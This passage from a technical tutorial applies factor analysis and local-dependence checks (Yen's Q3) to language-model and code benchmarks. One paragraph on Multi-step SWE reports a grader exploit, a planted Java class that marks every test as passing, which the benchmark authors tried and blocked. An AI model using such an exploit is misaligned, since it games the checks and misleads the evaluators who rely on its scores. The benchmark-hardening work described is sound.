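An analyst can calculate a linking shift whether or not the splits measure the same thing. In the earlier example, P, Q and R all differed by −1.0 between repair and translation. If the differences had been −2.0, −1.0 and 0.0, their average would still have been −1.0, and the analyst would have applied the same shift. Even then, the items within each split could have fit their curves well.

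But the three models would now have different relative strengths on the two tasks. If each ability estimate has a standard error of 0.2, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 0.28, so chance is unlikely to explain differences that range from −2.0 to 0.0. Analysts should look at the individual differences before averaging them into a link.

Equal differences are only limited evidence of a single ability. If developers who improve their models at repair usually improve them at translation too, two distinct abilities can rise together across the pool. The link would then be stable and the difficulty scale would predict results well, but the scale could still fail for a new model trained heavily on only one of the two tasks.

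## Testing whether one ability explains the results

Factor analysis can often distinguish a single ability from two abilities that are correlated across models. It explains the correlations between many scores in terms of a few unobserved factors, which correspond to the abilities in item response theory. If translation and repair depend on one ability, a single factor should reproduce all the correlations between their scores. If translation also requires an ability that repair does not, translation scores will correlate more strongly with each other than a single factor predicts.

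A score's loading, λ, measures how strongly the score depends on a factor. With one factor and standardised scores, the loading is the correlation between the score and the factor, so the factor explains 36 per cent of the variance in a task's scores if the task has a loading of 0.6. Loadings and discriminations can be converted into each other. For a right-or-wrong item and one normally distributed ability, the discrimination, a, is about 1.7λ/√(1 − λ²), so a loading of 0.6 corresponds to a discrimination of about 1.3.

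### Correlating right-or-wrong results

Ordinary correlations are misleading when items differ in difficulty. If 90 per cent of models solve one item and 10 per cent solve another, the correlation between the two can't exceed 0.11, even if a single ability decides every result. Easy items then correlate best with easy items, and hard items with hard ones, which can produce a spurious factor that reflects only difficulty.

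The tetrachoric correlation avoids this problem. It assumes that each result depends on a hidden, normally distributed quantity, and that a model solves the item when this quantity passes a threshold. The analyst estimates the correlation between the hidden quantities from the shares of models that solved both items, only one or neither. For example, if half the models solve each item and 40 per cent solve both, the ordinary correlation is 0.60 and the tetrachoric correlation is 0.81.

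The estimated correlation between two items is unreliable when the pool of models is small. If no model solves the harder item while failing the easier one, the best estimate is a correlation of 1, and with 16 models that will happen often. Lucky guesses also distort the estimate, because the method doesn't account for the chance of solving an item by guessing.

Averaging the items within each task gives scores that can be analysed with ordinary correlations and far fewer parameters. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, analyses benchmark averages because there are many more questions than models. But averages hide any second ability within a task. In CrossCodeBench, clone detection is a single task, so an analysis of task averages couldn't distinguish an ability specific to clone detection from noise.

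### Counting dimensions by parallel analysis

The next step is to estimate how many dimensions are needed to explain the correlations. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, then the uncorrelated weighted sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. Each sum is a component, and its eigenvalue is the variance it captures. With ten standardised scores, the eigenvalues add up to 10, so a component with an eigenvalue of 5 captures half the variance.

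Even unrelated scores produce some eigenvalues above 1 by chance. Parallel analysis estimates how large these would be:

1. Calculate the eigenvalues of the real correlation matrix.
2. Shuffle each column of scores separately, which removes the correlations but keeps each column's distribution.
3. Calculate the eigenvalues again, and repeat the shuffling many times.
4. Starting with the largest, count the real eigenvalues that exceed the average (or the 95th percentile) of their shuffled counterparts, stopping at the first that does not.

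Suppose a benchmark has two splits, A and B, with five tasks each. Every task loads 0.6 on a general factor and 0.5 on a group factor for its own split, and the three factors are uncorrelated. Two tasks from the same split then correlate at 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.61, and two tasks from different splits correlate at 0.6² = 0.36. The two largest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are 5.24 and 1.64, and the other eight are all 0.39.

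With 200 models, shuffled data would give a second eigenvalue a little under 1.3, so parallel analysis would usually detect the second dimension. With 16 models, shuffled data would give about 1.9, and the analysis would often miss the second dimension even though the splits differ a lot.

Standard parallel analysis can also miss a second ability when the first is very strong, however many models there are. Suppose a general factor explains 75 per cent of the variance in each of ten benchmarks, and a second ability explains all the remaining variance in three of them. The second eigenvalue is then at most 0.75, but shuffled data always give a second eigenvalue above 1. Versions that analyse only shared variance are more sensitive. Smaller group factors may therefore exist even when parallel analysis finds only one factor.

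### Comparing four structures

Parallel analysis gives a number of dimensions but doesn't specify which tasks depend on which. Confirmatory factor analysis fits a structure that the analyst has stated in advance. Four structures are useful for a benchmark with held-out splits:

| Structure | Assumption | Fit to the two-split example |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | All tasks depend on one ability | Predicts a correlation of about 0.47 for every pair of tasks |
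| Correlated factors | Each split has its own ability, and these abilities correlate | Exact, with loadings of 0.78 and a correlation of 0.59 between abilities |
| Second-order | Each split has its own ability, which partly depends on a general one | Exact, with split abilities loading 0.77 on the general one |
| Bifactor | Each task depends directly on a general factor and on a separate, uncorrelated factor for its split | Exact, with loadings of 0.6 and 0.5 |

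Only the one-factor model fails to fit the correlations here. The other three reproduce them perfectly, so we can't choose between them by fit alone. A second-order model is a bifactor model in which the ratio of general to group loading is the same for all tasks in a split, so the bifactor model always fits the same data at least as well. It fits better when, say, one translation task depends mainly on general ability and another mainly on knowledge of a particular language.

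Two splits are also too few to establish how much each depends on the general factor. The same correlations would arise if split A's tasks loaded 0.72 on the general factor and 0.30 on their group factor, while split B's loaded 0.50 and 0.60. The correlations between splits would still be 0.36, and those within each split would still be about 0.61. The general loading of 0.6 and group loading of 0.5 follow from the data only if the analyst assumes that both splits depend equally on the general factor. A third split that correlates with the other two would make this assumption unnecessary.

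The grouping of tasks is a hypothesis. Tasks could share a factor because they belong to the same split, have the same type of output or use the same programming language. An analyst with results from enough models can fit each grouping and compare the fits.

### How close is close enough?

The root mean square error of approximation, or RMSEA, measures the misfit per degree of freedom:

RMSEA = √(max(χ² − df, 0) / (df × (N − 1)))

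χ² measures the gap between the observed correlations and those the fitted structure implies, N is the number of models, and df is the number of correlations minus the number of free parameters. Ten tasks have 45 correlations and a one-factor structure has ten loadings, so df is 35. Federiakin counts values below 0.05 as good, from 0.05 up to 0.08 as acceptable, and 0.08 or above as poor.

In the two-split example, a one-factor model has an RMSEA of about 0.19, which is clearly poor. If noisier scores halved every loading, to 0.30 on the general factor and 0.25 on the group factor, the RMSEA would fall to about 0.04, which counts as good. The balance between the two factors would be unchanged, but noise weakens all the correlations, which shrinks the gaps between the observed correlations and those the one-factor model predicts. Single items are noisier than task averages, so an analysis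 of items can appear to support one ability when an analysis of task averages from the same benchmark rejects it.

The χ² test has the opposite problem. It tests whether one factor fits exactly, which is almost never true of a real benchmark, so the result depends heavily on how many models the analyst has collected. In the noisy example, the test would reject the one-factor model almost every time with 4,000 models, but usually wouldn't with 100.

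It is usually better to assume that exact unidimensionality is false and estimate how much the departure from it matters for the intended use. Stout's essential independence gives a theoretical reason to tolerate small departures. In the original example, average scores on splits A and B correlate at 0.52. If scores are normally distributed, the better of two random models on one split is also better on the other only about 68 per cent of the time, so the first split is a poor guide for a developer choosing a model for the second.

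### How much of a score is general

Three indices describe the balance between general and group factors. Explained common variance, or ECV, is the general factor's share of all the variance that the factors explain:

ECV = Σλ_g² / (Σλ_g² + Σλ_s²)

where λ_g is a task's loading on the general factor and λ_s is its loading on its group factor. In the example this is 3.6 / (3.6 + 2.5) = 0.59.

The other two describe the summed score. Total omega is the share of the score's variance that comes from any of the factors, and is a measure of reliability. Hierarchical omega counts only the general factor. Loadings add up before squaring, because tasks that share a factor reinforce each other in the sum:

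| Source of variance | All ten tasks | One split of five |
|---|---|---|
| General factor | (10 × 0.6)² = 36.0 | (5 × 0.6)² = 9.0 |
| Group factors | 2 × (5 × 0.5)² = 12.5 | (5 × 0.5)² = 6.25 |
| Specific to single tasks, including noise | 10 × 0.39 = 3.9 | 5 × 0.39 = 1.95 |
| Total | 52.4 | 17.2 |
| Total omega | 48.5 / 52.4 = 0.93 | 15.25 / 17.2 = 0.89 |
| Hierarchical omega | 36.0 / 52.4 = 0.69 | 9.0 / 17.2 = 0.52 |

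A developer who tested models only on split A would get scores with a high reliability of 0.89, but only 52 per cent of the variance in those scores comes from the ability that split A shares with split B. Another 36 per cent is just as repeatable but is specific to split A.

A total score can be highly reliable even if the tasks share no common ability. If there were no general factor and each task loaded 0.78 on its split's factor, the two splits would be unrelated, but the sum of all ten tasks would still have a reliability of 0.89. This is because reliability measures how well a score would agree with a score from similar tasks, which here would also be half from A and half from B.

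Adding tasks raises reliability but may not make the score more general. With unlimited tasks from the same two splits, total omega approaches 1 but hierarchical omega never exceeds 0.74. Ten splits of five tasks each, with the same loadings, would raise hierarchical omega to 0.92 because the group factors partly cancel out in the sum. ECV stays at 0.59 in both cases. In CrossCodeBench, for example, a total over all the evaluation tasks would be very reliable but would mostly reflect translation.

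Any uncertainty in the loadings also affects all three indices. If the general loadings were 0.72 for split A and 0.50 for split B, instead of 0.6 for both, the correlations would be the same, but the general factor would account for 75 per cent of the variance in split A's score and 36 per cent in split B's.

### Six structures and 4,000 models

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the model-sharing company Hugging Face. The study used 4,287 submitted models and six benchmarks, which cover broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro), difficult reasoning (BBH), graduate-level science (GPQA), competition mathematics (MATH Level 5), reasoning about stories (MuSR) and following instructions (IFEval). None is a code benchmark, so the results are a guide to the method but only indirect evidence about code tasks.

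The benchmarks contain more than 20,000 items, too many for one analysis, so the team drew 400 random samples, each with a few items from every benchmark. They fitted every structure to each sample and combined the results. Besides the four structures above, they tested a model with six uncorrelated benchmark factors, which people implicitly assume when they report a separate score for each benchmark, and a bifactor model whose group factors could correlate.

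They used two checks to guard against flexible models that fit noise. First, they predicted results left out of the fitting and scored the predictions by AUC, which here is the chance that a random success receives a higher predicted probability than a random failure. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Second, they randomly reassigned items to benchmarks, keeping the number in each group the same, and fit the structures again. If a structure fits nearly as well after shuffling, its fit has little to do with the benchmarks.

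The table also shows the comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how much better the model fits than one with no correlations. A perfect fit scores 1, and analysts conventionally want at least 0.95.

| Structure | RMSEA | CFI, real groups | CFI, shuffled groups | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated factors | 0.090 | 0.344 | 0.113 | 0.90 |
| One factor | 0.059 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.87 |
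| Correlated factors | 0.054 | 0.804 | 0.779 | 0.55 |
| Second-order | 0.054 | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.89 |
| Bifactor | 0.049 | 0.843 | 0.797 | 0.91 |
| Bifactor with correlated groups | 0.043 | 0.886 | 0.869 | 0.58 |

There is very strong evidence that benchmark abilities are correlated. A one-factor model fits far better than a model with uncorrelated abilities, and adding group factors improves the fit again. Hardy and colleagues prefer the ordinary bifactor model, which combines good fit with the best prediction. It fit better than every simpler structure in all the samples. The version with correlated group factors fit better still but predicted poorly, so the team treat it as a check on flexibility.

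Absolute fit is harder to judge. The one-factor model is acceptable and the bifactor model is good by RMSEA, but every structure is poor by CFI. Hardy and colleagues warn that the usual cut-offs come from simulations with 200 to 500 test takers and fewer than 30 items, so they rely on comparisons between structures instead.

Uncorrelated factors predict almost as well as the bifactor model (0.90 against 0.91), even though they fit the correlations by far the worst. This is probably because a language model's other GPQA results already predict its success on a GPQA item, so knowing how GPQA relates to mathematics adds little. Good prediction within familiar benchmarks is therefore weak evidence for a general factor. Leaving out a whole benchmark would be a stronger test, and closer to the problem of held-out tasks.

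The low AUC of the correlated-factors model is also puzzling. The model has only nine more free parameters than the second-order model, whose AUC was 0.89, and the two had the same median absolute error. Overfitting to noise doesn't seem to fully explain such a large drop, and trouble estimating the factors may have contributed.

The shuffled groups are more informative. Moving from one factor to the bifactor model raises CFI by 0.083, and 0.037 of that gain remains when the groups are random. So nearly half of the benefit of benchmark factors comes from the model's added flexibility, or from relationships that cut across benchmarks. For the bifactor model with correlated groups, 87 per cent of the gain remains after shuffling. RMSEA gives stronger support for the benchmark groups in the ordinary bifactor model, since almost all of the improvement disappears after shuffling. The benchmark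 groups reflect real structure, but they don't fully describe how the items cluster.

The benchmark factors are also hard to measure once the general factor is taken out. On test data, the bifactor model's general factor had a median reliability of 0.85. The instruction-following and mathematics factors had reliabilities of 0.68 and 0.62, and the other four, including GPQA's, were between 0.25 and 0.29. A developer couldn't use these samples to tell which of two models has more GPQA-specific ability.

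However, some group factors behave like distinct abilities. In an analysis that controlled for model size and contributor, models that used a chat template scored 1.82 units higher on the IFEval factor and 1.03 units lower on the MuSR factor. These are associations in public data, so tuning may not have caused them, but a single ability would not explain higher scores on one factor and lower scores on the other.

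None of the six structures accounted for all the dependence between items. After fitting each one, Hardy and colleagues estimated the remaining correlations between pairs of items and found that all six tended to underestimate relationships between benchmarks. A tendency that the structures leave out, such as following the required format, could produce this pattern by affecting items across benchmarks.

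The results also call for caution because many of the submitted models are related. The later analyses adjusted for this by grouping models by contributor, but the comparison of six structures treated the submissions as separate cases. Some of the group factors could therefore reflect response patterns shared within a few large model families. Using 400 samples of items can't reveal this, because each sample uses largely the same models.

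### Studies that find one factor

Other studies support a single factor more strongly. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. They conclude that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

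Their new tests suggest how much this depends on the choice of benchmarks. One uses Raven's matrices, visual puzzles in which the test taker completes a pattern. Scores on the image version correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract visual reasoning, but at only 0.09 with average performance on standard benchmarks. Both correlations are very imprecise, because the first comes from six models and the second from at most ten. Still, a second factor can't appear in an analysis that includes no tests of it.

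Federiakin studied two versions of the same Hugging Face leaderboard and also concluded that all the benchmarks share a general factor. On the first version, with 3,792 models, loadings ranged from 0.65 to nearly 1.00, but the one-factor model fit badly, with an RMSEA of 0.304. A model can have high loadings and still fit badly because loadings measure how strong the shared factor is, while the RMSEA measures what that factor fails to explain.

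Federiakin then added extra correlations between pairs of benchmarks one at a time, each time choosing the one that would improve the fit most. On the first version, the RMSEA was 0.209 after two additions, and a third produced a negative variance, which is impossible. On the second version, which had 1,543 models and scores corrected for guessing, four additions reduced the RMSEA from 0.092 to 0.052.

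Each added correlation is in effect a small factor that two benchmarks share, so the final model has one dominant dimension and several minor ones. Choosing correlations by how much they improve the fit also risks capturing noise. The procedure picked a mostly different set when it used uncorrected scores from the same models. The general factor explains more than 90 per cent of the variance in BBH and MMLU-Pro scores, but only 27 to 40 per cent in the other four benchmarks.

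*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analyses 19 models with scores on HumanEval, a code benchmark, and four tests of knowledge, mathematics and science. The first component explained 90 per cent of the variance in these scores. Later models tend to be better at everything, which inflates such figures. After Krakauer removed a linear trend in release date from each benchmark, the share fell to 77 per cent, and parallel analysis still supported only one dimension. Krakauer cites a comparable figure of 66 per cent from Ilić and Gignac (2024), who analysed 591 models.

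The claim that this general factor is now splitting into several has much weaker support. Krakauer divided the models into four periods, containing 3, 8, 7 and 4 models, and found that the first component's share of the variance in four benchmarks rose from 79 to 92 per cent, then fell to 80 and then 64. With four models, four unrelated benchmarks would give a first component of roughly 60 per cent on average, so the last figure is close to what chance would produce. Krakauer acknowledges that the data can't confirm a second factor.

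Krakauer also removed the first component and examined the remaining correlations. HumanEval correlated at 0.53 with GSM8K, the school mathematics test, and at −0.68 with the science test GPQA Diamond. The average remaining correlation was −0.24, which Krakauer reads as a sign of specialised abilities under the general one. But the first component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's five remaining scores add up to nearly zero and must correlate at about −0.25 on average, regardless of the models' abilities. The positive correlation between HumanEval and GSM8K is more interesting, though it is based on 19 models and the remaining tenth of the variance.

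### Evidence for more than one factor

Federiakin cites a contrasting result by Burnell and colleagues (2023), who described language-model performance with three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Differences in models, benchmarks and rules for counting factors could all contribute to the disagreement. Such data often contain one large factor and several small ones, and researchers differ on which small ones to count.

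Work by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fits this description. It found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Applying the arithmetic of the two-split example to these medians gives an explained common variance of about 0.68 / 0.79, or 0.86. This figure is rough and probably too high. Epoch AI points out that sparse data covering many years raise the correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

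Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a dataset dominated by a single dimension. It jokingly calls the remaining variation "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. Residuals in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* connect this pattern with coding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its single capability score predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. The paper calls this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different strengths.

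If coding is a partly separate strength, it would appear as a group factor in a mixed collection of benchmarks but would become part of the general factor in a collection of only code tasks. A general factor found in CrossCodeBench would therefore differ from the one found on a language-model leaderboard. The leaderboard results also can't show whether code tasks divide further, for example into translation and repair, because most of them include few or no code benchmarks.

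### Several abilities within one item

Group factors describe abilities that some tasks need and others don't. A single item that requires several abilities at once is a harder case. To fix a reported bug, an agent has to understand the report, find the right file, write a correct change and submit it in the expected form. CrossCodeBench's clone detection also combines skills, because exact match requires a correct judgement and a valid label.

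Items that require two abilities can look unidimensional. Suppose success on every item depends on the equally weighted sum of θ₁, the ability to locate faults, and θ₂, the ability to write code. A model with θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = −1 then has the same chance of success on each item as one with θ₁ = −1 and θ₂ = 2. The sum θ₁ + θ₂ behaves as one ability, local independence holds, and factor analysis of these items cannot detect that there are two. A new task that requires only fault location would distinguish the two models.

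One factor therefore means that the items use abilities in a constant mixture, which may include many abilities. Krakauer mentions that Thomson made a similar objection to general intelligence in 1916. If there were 100 independent coding skills and each task drew on 60 of them at random, two tasks would share 36 skills on average, so their scores would correlate at about 36/60 = 0.6. Every pair of tasks would have roughly the same correlation, and a one-factor model would fit well with loadings of 0.77, even though no single ability produced the scores.

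Sometimes strength in one skill can't make up for weakness in another. If an agent finds the right file 90 per cent of the time and writes a correct change in 50 per cent of those cases, it solves 45 per cent of the items. Differences between agents then come mainly from whichever step they still find hard. If nearly all agents in the pool can find the file, the scores measure how well they write the change. A later generation of agents might all be good at writing changes and differ mainly in how well they find files. The same items would show one factor in both generations, but it would reflect writing changes in the first and finding files in the second.

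To detect whether a score combines several abilities, a benchmark needs items that vary which abilities they require. Evaluators could give the agent the correct file in only some versions of an item, or require a fixed answer format in only some versions. If the versions rank models differently, the original score combined at least two abilities.

### Why a bifactor model can fit for the wrong reasons

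A bifactor model lets each item depend on both a general factor and a group factor, so it can fit well even when general ability plus separate group abilities is the wrong description. Hardy and colleagues note that in human data it tends to overestimate the general factor and to absorb dependence between particular items. Nobody has studied whether it does the same for language models, but the gain that remained under random grouping suggests that it does to some extent. Related models can also produce a false group factor, such as the apparent Java ability in the earlier example with two base models.

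Assuming that group factors are uncorrelated can also mislead. Suppose three splits, X, Y and Z, have abilities that correlate at 0.8 between X and Y but at only 0.3 between Z and each of the others. A bifactor model can reproduce these correlations exactly if the general factor explains 80 per cent of the variance in ability on X and Y but only 11 per cent on Z, with the group factors explaining the rest. The "general" factor is then mostly whatever X and Y have in common, which might be a programming language or a prompt template. Unequal loadings like these are a sign of this problem, which fit statistics don't detect.

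Analysts can guard against these errors by fitting the structure to some model families and testing it on others, using both the real groups and shuffled ones. They can also leave out one split at a time and estimate the general factor from the rest. If removing the translation split substantially changes the models' general scores, the factor depended heavily on translation. If the scores barely change and also predict success on the missing split, the case for a common dimension is much stronger.

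## Checking whether items are linked by more than ability

Factor analysis can find an ability that many items share, but it often misses links between two or three items. For example, two repair items might involve the same badly documented function, so a model that misunderstands the function fails both. Such links violate local independence because results on the two items remain related even among models of equal ability. To find them, an analyst fits an item response model and checks whether its prediction errors on one item correlate with its errors on another.

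### Yen's Q3

A residual is the actual result minus the predicted chance of success. If a model has a 73 per cent chance of solving an item, its residual is 0.27 when it succeeds and −0.73 when it fails. Q3, which Wendy Yen proposed in 1984, is the correlation between two items' residuals across test takers. In the earlier example of two items that both required Java, the predicted chance was 0.50 on each item, but about 40 per cent of models solved both. Q3 for that pair would be about 0.58.

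Even when local independence holds, Q3 is slightly negative on average. The analyst estimates each model's ability from the same items, so positive residuals on some items must balance negative residuals on others. With n items, the average is about −1/(n − 1), which is −0.11 for ten items and −0.01 for 94. To correct for this, Yen suggests adding 1/(n − 1) to each correlation, according to the manual page *Table 23.99 Largest residual correlations for items* for the item response software Winsteps. Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017), in *Critical Values for Yen's Q3*, instead subtract the average observed correlation.

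### Setting a cut-off by simulation

Researchers have flagged pairs at anything from 0.1 to 0.7, often without giving a reason. Christensen and colleagues show that no single cut-off works, because the largest Q3 that arises by chance depends on the numbers of items and test takers. They recommend simulating it for each dataset:

1. Fit the item response model, calculate Q3 for every pair of items, and subtract the average.
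2. Use the fitted abilities and item parameters to simulate a response matrix in which local independence holds.
3. Fit the model to the simulated matrix and record its largest adjusted Q3.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. The cut-off is the value that only 5 per cent of the simulated matrices exceed.

They tried this on teachers' ratings of nine kinds of hyperactive or impulsive behaviour in 566 Danish schoolchildren. "Blurts out answers" and "Difficulty awaiting turn" had a Q3 of 0.34. Subtracting the average Q3 of −0.12 gives an adjusted value of 0.46. Only 1 per cent of 10,000 simulated datasets had an adjusted value above 0.31, so chance is a poor explanation for the link.

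The cut-off is much lower for a pair that the analyst names in advance. In the same data, the cut-off at the 5 per cent level was an unadjusted Q3 of 0.05 to 0.07 for a single named pair, compared with 0.19 for the largest value among all 36 pairs. Analysts therefore benefit from listing suspected links, such as items from the same repository, before calculating anything.

In wider simulations, the cut-off for the largest adjusted Q3 stayed around 0.2. But these simulations had only 10 to 20 items and 200 to 1,000 people, whereas code benchmarks usually have more items and fewer test takers. Here is roughly what chance alone would produce if all test takers were independent:

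| Response matrix | Pairs of items | Pairs above 0.20 by chance | Typical largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 translation tasks, 16 test takers | 4,371 | about 1,000 | 0.76 |
| 473 SWE-bench Verified items, 166 runs | 111,628 | about 540 | 0.33 |

These figures also assume that residuals are roughly normal. Residual correlations between very hard items can be more extreme. For example, if the same single run solved two items and every other run failed both, their residuals would correlate at nearly 1.

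A study needs about 150 independent test takers to detect a true residual correlation of 0.2 four times out of five if it tests one pair of items named in advance, and about 630 if it searches all 4,371 pairs. With fewer test takers, the analyst can instead compare the average Q3 for pairs within suspected clusters with the average for pairs that span two clusters, then shuffle the cluster labels to see how large a difference chance would produce. Averaging over many pairs reduces noise, but related test takers can still create a false pattern.

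### Alternatives to Q3

Christensen and colleagues prefer tests with a known distribution when software provides them. Chen and Thissen's X² and G² statistics compare how many test takers solved both items, only the first, only the second, or neither with the numbers the model predicts. With 16 test takers, these four counts average four each, which is too few for the usual chi-squared approximation. Mantel–Haenszel tests check for an association between two items among test takers with similar total scores, but a small pool leaves only one or two test takers at each score.

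Score tests, which Hardy and colleagues used on language-model benchmarks, estimate how much the model's fit would improve if the residuals of two items were allowed to correlate. They also rely on large-sample approximations. Finch and Jeffers developed a permutation test based on Q3 that controls false alarms and detects more real links than the fixed 0.2 rule. The permutation test doesn't need a theoretical distribution, but it can't make up for a lack of independent test takers.

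Whatever the method, someone has to read the flagged items. In a survey of students, *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing (2026)* found an adjusted Q3 of 0.24 for two items that both asked about the form of a tensor product. Another pair had an adjusted Q3 of −0.23, which the researchers did not attribute to shared content or a fault. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook (2025)* also warns that a low Q3 does not guarantee independence.

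### How code items become linked

One of CrossCodeBench's sources, XLCoST, has matching programs in seven programming languages, which allows 42 directions of translation. A model that misunderstands the algorithm in a Java program will probably get both the Python and C# translations wrong. If both tasks' evaluation sets include that program, the two failures reflect the same misunderstanding.

CrossCodeBench draws an average of 3.3 tasks from each source dataset. Its splits keep training and evaluation datasets apart, but two evaluation tasks can still come from the same dataset. Niu and colleagues criticise the datasets XLCoST and CodeNet as benchmarks of cross-task generalisation because all the tasks in each come from a single collection. The same criticism applies, on a smaller scale, to CrossCodeBench evaluation tasks that share a source dataset.

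Shared wording in the instructions can also link tasks. CrossCodeBench based its task definitions on five initial sentence patterns, which it reused where possible. If a model misreads one pattern, it may score lower on every task that uses it, including tasks from different datasets.

**Issues from one repository.** Bulut found that the repository explains 7 per cent of the variation in item difficulty on SWE-bench Verified. Items from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, were clearly easier than those from astropy, an astronomy library. An item response model already allows for such differences in difficulty. Bulut didn't test for dependence, which would mean that some agents do better on scikit-learn items than their overall ability predicts, perhaps because their training included more of scikit-learn's code.

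**Shared test programs.** In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) describe attacks they tried on their own benchmark's grading programs, including a planted Java class that reported every test as passing. They blocked this attack, but on a benchmark without that fix, an agent using it would pass every item with the same weakness, whatever the agent's ability. If the weakness affected all the items equally, it would become part of θ, and Q3 could not reveal it.

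SWE-bench agents attempt each issue separately, so one patch can't break another. Multi-step SWE has 574 steps in 69 chains of 5 to 15 steps, and each step starts from the code the agent left after the previous one. In one chain, the agent speeds up parts of the cryptography library BoringSSL, and its work on one encryption mode relies on the AES cipher from the first step. Most grading programs also retest earlier behaviour, so an old bug can make a new step fail.

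Zeng and colleagues ran nine models four times on each chain. A step passed 70.2 per cent of the time after a pass but only 14.1 per cent after a failure. These figures combine strong and weak models, but differences in ability explain only a small part of the gap. If each model passed steps independently at its own average rate, the figures would be about 40 and 33 per cent.

Differences in difficulty between chains probably explain some of the rest. An evaluator could measure how much errors carry over by starting each step from a correct solution to the previous steps and comparing the results. Zeng and colleagues plan to do this.

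Tests for people have milder versions of the same problem. *An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory (2017)* reports a Q3 of 0.51 for two physics questions, where knowing the answer to the first helped students answer the second.

### How ignored links distort the results

#### Standard errors that are too small

Linked items repeat some of the same information. The formula used earlier for families of related models, N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), also roughly estimates the effective number of items, where N is the number of items, m is the number of items in each cluster and ρ is the residual correlation within a cluster.

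Suppose CrossCodeBench's 94 translation tasks fell into clusters of about ten, with a residual correlation of 0.2 within each cluster. They would carry about as much information as 34 independent tasks (94 / 2.8). An analysis that ignored the clusters would report a standard error of 0.20 when the real one was about 0.33. Adding more tasks to the same clusters would help only a little, because the effective number of independent tasks could never exceed 47.

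Residual correlations far below any usual cut-off can matter in large clusters. SWE-bench Verified has 500 items from 12 repositories. If the repositories were equal in size and residuals within each correlated at only 0.02, the items would carry about as much information as 276 independent ones. A search for individual pairs above 0.20 would miss this dependence, so the average correlation within clusters is often more useful than the largest value.

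#### Inflated discrimination

In a two-parameter model, items in a cluster can look better at measuring ability than they are. Suppose ten items depend equally on general coding ability, so that any two have a tetrachoric correlation of 0.25. Five of them come from one repository, which raises the correlations among those five to 0.45. A least-squares fit with one factor gives these results:

| Items | True loading | Estimated loading | True discrimination | Estimated discrimination |
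|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five from one repository | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| Five others | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Each repository item now counts almost 1.8 times as much towards θ as each of the other items. Its maximum Fisher information also appears more than twice as high as it really is, so a method that selects the most informative items would favour those from the repository.

The Rasch model gives all items the same steepness, so it cannot show inflated discrimination. Instead, linked items may follow the predicted curve more closely than expected by chance. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* treats this "overfit" as a possible sign of local dependence.

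#### A cluster that looks like a general factor

If a cluster is large enough, θ may mostly measure whatever its items share. Translation makes up 94 of CrossCodeBench's 112 evaluation tasks (84 per cent). As an extreme case, suppose the translation tasks correlate at 0.3 with each other, purely because they share datasets and languages, and the other 18 tasks are uncorrelated with them and with each other. The first eigenvalue would be 28.9 and no other would exceed 1. With enough models, parallel analysis would find a single dimension, on which the translation tasks had loadings of about 0.55.

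Q3 would not reveal the mistake, because the fitted θ would already account for the correlations between translation tasks, leaving little correlation between their residuals. Near-zero loadings on the other 18 tasks would be the warning sign. An analyst could also estimate θ from those 18 tasks and just one translation task. The residuals of the remaining translation tasks would then be strongly correlated.

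### Published results for language models

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* reports Q3 for HellaSwag, GSM8K and three other benchmarks: TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness, ARC, which tests science knowledge, and WinoGrande, which tests the interpretation of pronouns. The last two columns use Q3 after adjustment for its average:

| Benchmark | Models | Items | Average Q3 | Pairs above 0.20 | Pairs above 0.30 |
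|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 3,467 | 5,600 | 0.004 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| GSM8K | 3,775 | 1,306 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 4,635 | 627 | 0.011 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| ARC | 3,747 | 839 | 0.011 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| WinoGrande | 4,680 | 1,045 | 0.007 | 0.8% | 0.1% |

The researchers conclude that local independence holds reasonably well, and suggest that shared templates or topics caused the exceptions. Strong links seem rare, but if the 1 per cent figure applies to all of HellaSwag, a typical item has a Q3 above 0.20 with about 56 others. With thousands of models, few of those links can be due to chance.

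An average residual correlation near zero can also substantially reduce how much independent information the items provide. Taken at face value, an average of 0.011 would make 100 items equivalent to about 48 independent ones.

There are several reasons not to assume that code benchmarks would give similar results:

- The items are short, separate questions. They have no shared repositories or test programs, and no item builds on the model's earlier code.
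- The researchers had already removed items that correlated weakly with the total score. This could have removed items that shared a different ability, along with the evidence of their dependence.
- A fixed cut-off of 0.20 works much better with thousands of models than with the 16 to 166 test takers in the code examples above.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published Q3 or testlet analysis of a code benchmark. The check is often missing elsewhere too. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses item response theory to choose criteria for grading language models' answers. The mathematical guarantee for its selection method depends on local independence, but the paper leaves checking this with Q3 to future work.

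SWE-bench Verified would be a good place to start because its maintainers publish the result of every run on every item. An analyst could compare average Q3 within and between repositories without running any models.

### Remedies and their costs

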